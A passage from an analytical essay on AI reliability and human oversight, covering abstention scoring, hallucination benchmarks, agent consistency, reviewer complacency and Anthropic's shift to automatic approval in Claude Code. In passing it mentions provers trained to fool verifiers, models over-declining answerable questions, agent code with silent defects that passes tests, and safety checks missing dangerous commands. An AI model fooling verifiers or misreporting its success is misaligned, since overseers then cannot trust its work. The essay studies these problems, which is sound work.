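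Another model wrote the translation after the solver had reached its answer, so it also doesn't record how the solver got there. This doesn't matter if the argument is valid and the reader can check it. But the translation would be a poor guide to how the solver might behave on a different problem, which is what Lumbroso's test is meant to reveal.

### Proofs that software can check

With enough training, sneaky provers learned to fool several of Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean are much harder to fool. These programs check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Ding and colleagues describe them as sound and deterministic, meaning that they accept only valid proofs and always give the same verdict on the same proof. Their verdict doesn't depend on confident wording or on whether the proof reflects how the model found the result.

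In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that, according to OpenAI, the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Experts would need a long time to read that many papers line by line. Where a Lean proof exists, software can check the steps, and a mathematician can concentrate on the statement being proved.

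A person still has to check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, because the software checks only that the proof establishes the statement. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, for example, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0, and a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a mathematician would expect. A statement can also be trivially true. Any claim about all contracts that both have and lack a renewal clause is provable, because no such contracts exist.

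The person who checks the statement therefore also has to read the definitions it uses. This usually takes far less time than reading the proof, but she has to know both the mathematics and the formal language. She may never understand the proof itself. A Lean proof can run to thousands of lines that nobody could follow, so it can be verifiable without being legible.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, and formal proof would help the analyst only with the easy part of her job. Software could prove that a three-year contract that began on 1 March 2024 ended on 28 February 2027 if nobody renewed it, but she would still have to find out whether anybody had sent a renewal letter.

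## Declining to answer when the system does not know

When the file does not show whether anyone renewed a contract, it may be best for the system to give no end date. The analyst might get any of four cautious replies, only one of which is an abstention.

- "I can't tell from these files" is an abstention. An agent can do the same by stopping to ask a question.
- "I can't give legal advice" is a policy refusal. The system would give it however much it knew.
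- "Probably 28 February 2027" is a hedge, which still commits to a date.
- "Early 2027" is a coarser answer. It gives less information but is more likely to be right.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

Researchers use the term selective prediction for systems that answer some questions and decline others. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots the selective error rate at each level of coverage.

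The table does this for two of the invented systems from the section on confidence. Both get 900 of the 1,000 dates right, and each now withholds dates, starting with those it is least confident about.

| Dates answered | Coverage | Error rate, sorting system | Error rate, flat system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 900 | 90% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 800 | 80% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 400 | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |

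Withholding the 200 doubtful dates cuts the sorting system's error rate to a quarter. Withholding more doesn't lower it further, because the system gives the other 800 dates the same confidence. The flat system can only withhold dates at random, so its error rate never falls. Like the AUC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so calibration matters only when somebody has to choose a cut-off.

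The theory goes back to C. K. Chow, who in the 1950s studied machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a character when the chance of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If a wrong date costs $100 and finding the date by hand costs $25, the system should decline whenever the chance of error is above 25%. Chow proved that no other rule gives fewer errors at the same rate of rejection, provided the machine's probabilities are right.

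### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring makes guessing the best policy. An answer with a probability p of being right scores p points on average, and declining scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score even when the answer is unlikely to be right. If two models know the same things but one declines when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher.

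Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rank that response below a passable answer containing false claims.

Scoring is only part of the explanation in "Why Language Models Hallucinate". The paper also proves that a model's initial training on text leads to false statements even if the text has no errors, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but a developer aiming for high accuracy scores has little reason to do that.

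Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the test's instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The target is Chow's cut-off, expressed as a probability of being right.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 60% chance of being right | Expected score, 95% chance |
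|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | 0.50 |

At a target of 75%, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so declining is better. (The paper prints the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts*.)

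Earlier tests also penalised errors, but their instructions usually did not specify how confident a model should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state this confidence threshold because without it no single level of caution is best. They also want the threshold included in mainstream tests, such as those for programming, because a separate test of false claims would have little influence alongside a dozen accuracy scores. An auditor could then vary the threshold and check whether the model declines to answer more often as it rises, a property Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

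The arithmetic is sound, but the paper reports no experiment in which changing the tests made models more willing to decline. Developers can already penalise wrong answers in training, whatever the public tests reward. If they mostly don't, one reason may be public rankings, and another may be that users get annoyed when a model declines to answer.

### How models do when declining earns credit

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested how well 20 models abstain, or decline to answer, on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Larger models did little better. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in maths and science, which such training focuses on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from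 unsolvable problems but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Both papers tested models that developers have since replaced.

A more current picture comes from a test by the company Artificial Analysis, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. It asked models 6,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, without letting them search. The instructions told the model to answer only if confident. The main score is

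100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so declining scores 0 and a wrong answer cancels out a right one. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, this is a confidence target of 50%, which is low for medical or legal work.

The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. In April 2026, bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or about 37% of all questions.

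The same arithmetic gives approximate results for other models. The inputs are the scores and rates that Artificial Analysis and bb.lv published in April, and those in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from October 2026. The last column leaves out answers that were only partly right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
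|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | 46% | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (April) | 55% | 22% | 22% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36% against 50%. Opus declined more questions, but when the two models did answer, they were wrong about equally often.

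Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 show the trade-off between coverage and accuracy more clearly. Fable gave more right answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Carbon scores higher overall, 54 to 46. If a wrong answer did half as much harm as a right one did good, the two would be about level. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 3, Carbon would be far ahead. A user who looks up every answer might reasonably prefer Fable.

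Models have improved quickly on this test. When Jackson and colleagues published it in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the top score on the original questions, 44, according to Artificial Analysis. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

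A low hallucination rate on its own is weak evidence of reliability. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, 1%, but it is a very small model that can hardly have known most of the answers. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. It can therefore rise when a model improves by correctly answering some questions it used to decline, if the number of wrong answers stays the same.

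A model's ability to decline also does not simply follow its general ability. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Grok 4.20 set a record for not inventing answers but scored 48 on a general index, compared with 57 for the leaders. In April, a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, so training in reasoning does not have to ruin a model's ability to decline, though it may still give the model more opportunities to be wrong. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that on HalluHard, a test using three-turn conversations, more reasoning led to longer answers with more claims.

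Rankings have adopted Kalai and colleagues' proposal only to a small extent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a general index of nine tests in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. This gives developers a small reward for a model that declines to answer.

### Do models use their confidence to decide?

A model might decline because its confidence is low, or because it has learned that certain kinds of question call for "I don't know". Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model assigned to its choice. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option that let the model decline.

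GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as a question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was about 77%.

To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence questions, then calculated the difference between the two averages. They added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions when its activity was unaltered, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

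This is good evidence that something like confidence affects the decision, but the researchers may have changed more than confidence. They chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline, so the difference they added may partly represent the choice to decline itself.

Using confidence to decide when to answer does not make a model good at declining. When pushed most strongly towards low confidence, Gemma answered only a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When pushed most strongly towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Its accuracy was only 5.5 percentage points higher when it declined most questions, because its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

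Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to decline below a stated level of confidence. All of them responded to the instruction, but none followed it literally. When told to decline below 46% confidence, GPT-4o declined half the time even when its measured confidence was 80%. Gemma hardly ever declined until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well. A company that tells its system to answer only when 90% sure would therefore have to test how the system responds to that instruction.

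### A vaguer answer instead of none

A system that is unsure what day something happened may still be right about the year. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) points out that a hedge such as "probably March 10, 1879" does not show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. Answering "1879" shows that the system is confident about the year but not about the month or day.

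Researchers trained four models to answer at the level of detail their knowledge supported. For each question about when or where a famous person was born or died, they sampled 20 answers from the model and used the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared as the training answer. If the answers gave different days but the same year, the training answer was the year. If the answers had too little in common, it was "I don't know".

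Accuracy alone would be a bad measure here, because a model could score well by naming a century every time. Ellinger and Groh therefore gave a correct answer more credit the further it narrowed down a period of 1,000 years:

credit = log(1,000 / years left uncertain) / log(1,000 / length of one day in years).

A correct day earns 1 point, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct century about 0.18. A wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention earns 0. If a model has a 60% chance of being right about the day and a 95% chance of being right about the year, giving the day earns 0.20 points on average and giving the year earns about 0.46, so the year is the better answer even though it is less precise.

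The models often had this kind of partial knowledge. When the researchers shortened every date Ministral 3 3B gave to just the year, its accuracy rose from 38% to 75%. Training raised its average score on dates, which combines correctness and detail, from −0.24 to 0.30, compared with 0.15 for always giving the year. The two other small models also beat the best fixed level of detail after training, though one only barely did on dates.

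Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four models, did worse after training than it would have if the researchers had just shortened the dates in its original answers to the year. On new types of question, it gave more right answers after training, but it also gave wrong answers where it used to decline. These wrong answers accounted for 916 of the 1,103 cases in which its original response was better. Teaching a model that a rough answer is acceptable can make it less likely to decline.

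Whether a rough answer helps also depends on its use. "February 2027" is enough for the analyst to set a reminder in January, and she can see that she only needs to look up the day. Calendar software that needs an exact day can't use the answer.

### What an abstention hides from a checker

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o answered 637 of the 1,000 questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could decline, it answered 300 correctly and 134 incorrectly, and declined the other 566. If its forced choices are a fair guide to how it would have answered those 566, about 337 (60%) would have been right, not far below the 69% it got right among the questions it did answer.

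The instructions encouraged this over-abstention by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. With the same wording, abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% among the four main models. GPT-4o's measured confidence had an AUC of 0.90, so for a reader who could see it, it would have been a much better guide to the right answers than the model's decision to decline.

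A checker can use a doubtful answer. In the cost example, the analyst should look for a date herself only when the proposed one has more than a 65% chance of being wrong. Chow's rule, which does not allow for checking, would withhold every date with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. A system that follows it would leave out the dates between those two figures, which are the ones most worth her attention. It would also give her no way to rank the dates it did supply.

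Abstention also imposes one cut-off on everybody. A stated confidence lets a hospital demand 99% and a person settling a bet accept 51%. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, turn this idea into a score by averaging Kalai and colleagues' rewards and penalties over every possible target. A right answer given with confidence s earns s, and a wrong one earns

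s + ln(1 − s).

A wrong answer loses about 0.3 points at 60% confidence and about 3.6 at 99%. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so a system gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence. Users can then apply whatever cut-off they choose to that number.

A blank prevents overreliance better than a confidence score does, because nobody can rely on an answer they never see. Hedges protect people less, since participants in Kim, Liao and colleagues' medical experiment still usually agreed with an AI that hedged. For a patient who can't check, no answer may be safer than a doubtful one. For the analyst, a better design would show the proposed date, mark it as doubtful and keep it out of the calendar until she approves it. If the system has no date worth proposing, it could at least explain why, for example by noting that clause 2 refers to an amendment that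 isn't in the folder, so that she knows which document to ask for.

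## Task success rates and what they do to human checking

If the contract system improves from getting 90% of dates right to 95%, the analyst has half as many errors to find, but she may look for them less carefully.

### What a success rate leaves out

A group at Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divided the reliability of AI agents into four dimensions, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

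- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how often it breaks the rules it works under, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

Two agents with the same success rate can differ widely in consistency. On a single task, an agent's outcome consistency is

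(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. Five successes in five attempts score 1, and so do five failures, whereas three successes in five score 0.04. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1. An agent that succeeds three times in five on every task scores 0.04, although its success rate is also 60%. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three attempts and refuses the identical request in two.

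They prefer the agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks, because its developers can find the cause and its owner can avoid giving it those tasks. Inconsistency would help the analyst, though. If the system's errors fell on different contracts each time, she could run it twice and check only the dates that differed. At a 10% error rate, somewhat under 200 dates would differ, and they would include at least 90 of the 100 errors on the first list. A perfectly consistent system would repeat its wrong dates, so comparing the lists would reveal none of them. Comparing runs also wouldn't help with an agent that had already sent the termination notices.

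The Princeton group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the group used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The group ran agents five times on each task, and also tested them with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. The agents rated their confidence after finishing a task.

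Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The group reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Agents broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

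Two tests cover little of what agents do, and each model ran in only one software set-up per test. The predictability score also partly depends on accuracy, because it is one minus the Brier score. A system that always states a confidence equal to its accuracy would score 0.91 at 90% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%. Some of the small rise in reliability may therefore just reflect the rise in accuracy.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

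Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should grow with autonomy. Inconsistency is merely annoying when a person reviews each output, but it causes failures when outputs take effect at once. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable working alone.

The group argues that separate measures of reliability would be redundant only at perfect accuracy, in reply to the objection that better models will make them unnecessary. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and perfectly calibrated if it always claims 100% confidence. Current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

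The reply is right about an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, but a company can stop caring about reliability well before the agent is perfect. If one date in the thousand is wrong and the error costs $100, finding it can't save more than $100. If the error costs $1 million, the company would still pay a lot to find it. How soon capability makes the other measures redundant therefore depends on how much an error costs.

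The argument about autonomy also depends on the reviewer catching the agent's mistakes. Many companies rely on reviewers to do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation.

### Why people check less when a system succeeds more

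*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces this concern to Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Automating routine work turns people into supervisors, but it deprives them of the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Later research, including a 1993 paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, linked reliable automation to complacency, meaning that people monitor it less.

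Some of this is sensible, because under the cost rule, checks stop being worthwhile once errors are rare enough. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 AI users, one of whom described examining a system's work at first and then deciding, "Okay, I can offload this."

People also get worse at noticing rare problems even when they try to. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises monitoring research in which detection declines as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. These figures compare different testers, not the same person at different times.

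The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Skill is harder to study because it fades slowly. Another interviewee said that AI now generated everything and that, as a result, "my coding skills are getting rusty." This is one person's impression, but if it is common, the people who review an agent's code will get worse at it even while they remain as diligent as before.

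*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Each satisfactory answer encourages more reliance, and serious failures may be too rare to correct the overreliance. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and has no new data.

A more accurate system may leave fewer errors even if people check its work less well. Suppose the analyst catches 80 of 100 wrong dates, so 20 reach the calendar. If the system improves and makes only 50 errors, more than 20 will reach the calendar only if she catches fewer than 60% of them. That could well happen if she stops checking most of the dates. An experiment would therefore need to test whether people's checking gets worse faster than the AI improves.

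### Recruiters with good and bad advice

Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each reviewed 44 job applications and selected the candidates whose maths ability seemed above a certain level. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each candidate had done in maths.

He assigned the recruiters at random to four groups. One group had no AI. The other three saw recommendations that were right always, about 85% of the time (the "good AI") or about 75% of the time (the "bad AI"), and knew which kind they had. After four applications without AI and eight with feedback on each decision, they judged the 32 that counted. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

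Recruiters with the bad AI spent longer on each application than those with the good AI. They also did slightly better. Dell'Acqua reports the effects as regression coefficients, which Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, converts into rates:

| Group | Recruiters' correct decisions | AI's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – |
| Bad AI | 75.4% | 75% |
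| Good AI | 74.4% | 85% |

The one-point difference between the bad and good AI groups is not statistically significant. Dell'Acqua found a significant difference only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so the experiment is better evidence that good advice reduces effort than that it leads to worse decisions.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the good AI as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the bad AI as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded to this wording. If so, a company could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously.

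Collins's main objection is that the good AI would have been right 85% of the time if recruiters had always followed it. Recruiters were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have overruled it on at least a tenth of the applications and been wrong more often than right when they did. He concludes that companies should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right for guessing maths ability from a CV, where the recruiters were less accurate than either AI. It is less persuasive for the analyst, who can open the contract and find the answer.

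The difference also matters for Dell'Acqua's theory. In his mathematical model, a recruiter uses the AI's signal to work out the probability that a candidate is suitable. Examining the application always reveals whether the candidate is suitable, but costs a fraction C of the value of a right decision. She therefore examines it only if the probability is between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI produces more probabilities near 0 or 1, so she examines fewer applications.

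If half the candidates are suitable and C is 10%, his formulas give these results:

| | AI right 75% of the time alone | AI right 85% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Applications she examines | 80% | 49% |
| Wrong decisions | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Cost of effort and errors, as a share of the value of a right decision | 9.0% | 6.5% |

The better AI leads to more wrong decisions, as Dell'Acqua predicts, but the recruiter is better off overall because she saves more in effort than she loses through mistakes. An employer who benefits from the time saved might reasonably accept this, though the rejected candidates would not. These results assume that effort always reveals the truth, whereas recruiters in the experiment were right only 72% of the time on their own.

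### Errors that pass the tests

Reviewers have a better chance of catching errors in programming, because they can run the code. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks in the other two despite a silent defect, such as a mistake in an unusual case. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

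Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairs.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These figures suggest that if years of delegating erode programmers' skills, programmers will catch fewer errors, and practice at supervising agents won't make up for it. The size of the effect of programming skill is uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

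A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants found 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Still, the 11 cases came from six people, and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure, so the result needs to be replicated.

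Developers have other shortcuts besides trusting the tests. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. So although Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts, they may be judging the plan carefully and then assuming that the agent follows it.

Better displays don't necessarily make human checking more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

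### The most accurate AI and the best teammate

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues questioned whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate. The results of a human-AI team depend on which answers the AI gets wrong, because people accept some of its answers and redo others.

Suppose the analyst accepts 800 confident dates and redoes the other 200 correctly by hand. One system makes 100 errors, 20 of them among the confident dates. A more accurate system makes 80 errors, but 60 are among the confident dates. The calendar ends up with 20 errors from the less accurate system and 60 from the more accurate one.

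*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On a thousand contracts, that would be a difference of 96 reviews.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of experiments found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when the person was more accurate than the AI and to lose when the AI was more accurate. The recruiters with the good AI fit this pattern, since their accuracy was well below the AI's.

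Later evidence points to a problem with sending only the hard cases to people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so independent human judgement could have helped a lot. But when participants saw the model's two most likely answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Selective automation depends on people judging the hard cases for themselves, and showing them the model's answers made that harder.

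A proposed date makes the analyst's check easier, but it may also bias her towards a wrong answer. The bias should be weaker when she can settle the question by reading the contract, as she usually can for a date, than when she has only her own opinion to weigh against the system's answer.

### What experienced users of an agent do

Laboratory studies last an hour or two, so they can't show how people's checking changes over months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on this from Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

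Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up.

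The agent also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and in 11% of stops it asked for approval or confirmation before acting.

Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A better agent could explain both changes. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so the data can't rule out that staff were also missing more silent defects.

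Other companies' agents get less human supervision on harder tasks. Claude's classifications suggest that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Automatic approval becomes the default

When Anthropic first offered auto mode, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* called approving every file change and command a "safe default". In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

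The case for the change is that people were hardly reviewing anyway. They approved 97% of prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let certain commands run without approval.

The experiment with 1,053 testers supports this case. The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers blocked only six, or about 5%. If Anthropic had kept human approval as a second check on top of auto mode, it would have added almost nothing for prompts of this kind.

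Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some users may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, and Anthropic still recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes to live systems.

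Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since more work for Claude means more use of its product. Its announcement promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude running for hours, and reports that business users of the mode submit about 25% more code changes. The findings could still be correct, but Anthropic designed the comparison, chose what to publish and sells the system that did better.

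Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed in a blog post the next day that constant confirmations do not produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent verification of Anthropic's claims about attacks. He doubted that any version could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project. He responds by running agents where they can't reach anything valuable.

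The experiment also compared auto mode with a poor form of human review. A single dangerous command in a long series of prompts is close to the worst case for noticing a rare signal. The experiment doesn't show how well people would review five prompts a day, each for an action the automatic check flagged as doubtful. Auto mode partly works this way, because Claude sometimes asks the user after a block, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

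### Less oversight, or a different kind?

Automatic approval increases an agent's autonomy by definition, but it needn't reduce oversight by the same amount. If users mostly approve actions by reflex, they lose little when they stop being asked, and a user who watches the agent and stops it at the right moment may have more control than one who clicks "yes" a hundred times. Users can interrupt too late, but Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions on its developer platform are irreversible.

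It is unknown whether users stop the agent at the right moment, since the interruption rate counts how often people step in but not how often they should have. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. About 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in roughly 3% of turns.

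People also interrupt only when something looks wrong. Silent defects look fine, and Dissanayake's participants missed most of them even while working on the task in a laboratory. At home or in the office, people may not be watching at all. One interviewee described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users still supervise the AI, but it doesn't show that they catch as many errors as careful approval would. A company could measure the detection rate for staff who supervise by watching if it planted harmless errors in real sessions and recorded how many they stopped in time. Anthropic's vendor did something similar with permission prompts.

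When the agent pauses to ask, the user doesn't have to notice the problem first. Anthropic trains Claude to do this and recommends that other developers do the same, but it acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. Pausing at the right moments requires discrimination, which the Princeton group found had not improved consistently. The contract system might stop to ask about an illegible scan but continue without mentioning an amendment it never opened.

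## Whether the properties that help oversight also enable autonomy

If higher success rates make people more likely to stop checking, a developer or funder who wants people to stay in control might work on the other four properties instead: informative confidence, supported citations, testable reasoning and abstention. The argument for this has three premises.

1. These properties improve human judgement without raising the task success rate.
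2. They lose most of their value when no person looks at the output.
3. Developers can improve them separately from general capability.

If all three are true, work on these properties favours oversight over autonomy. For example, quoting the clause beside each date would help the analyst but make no difference if the calendar were filled in automatically. If software can read the clause as well as she can, though, the same work also helps a company that wants to do without her.

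### Can these properties raise the success rate?

The first premise holds for answers that already exist. Adding links to an answer can't make it more accurate, but in an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, links alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

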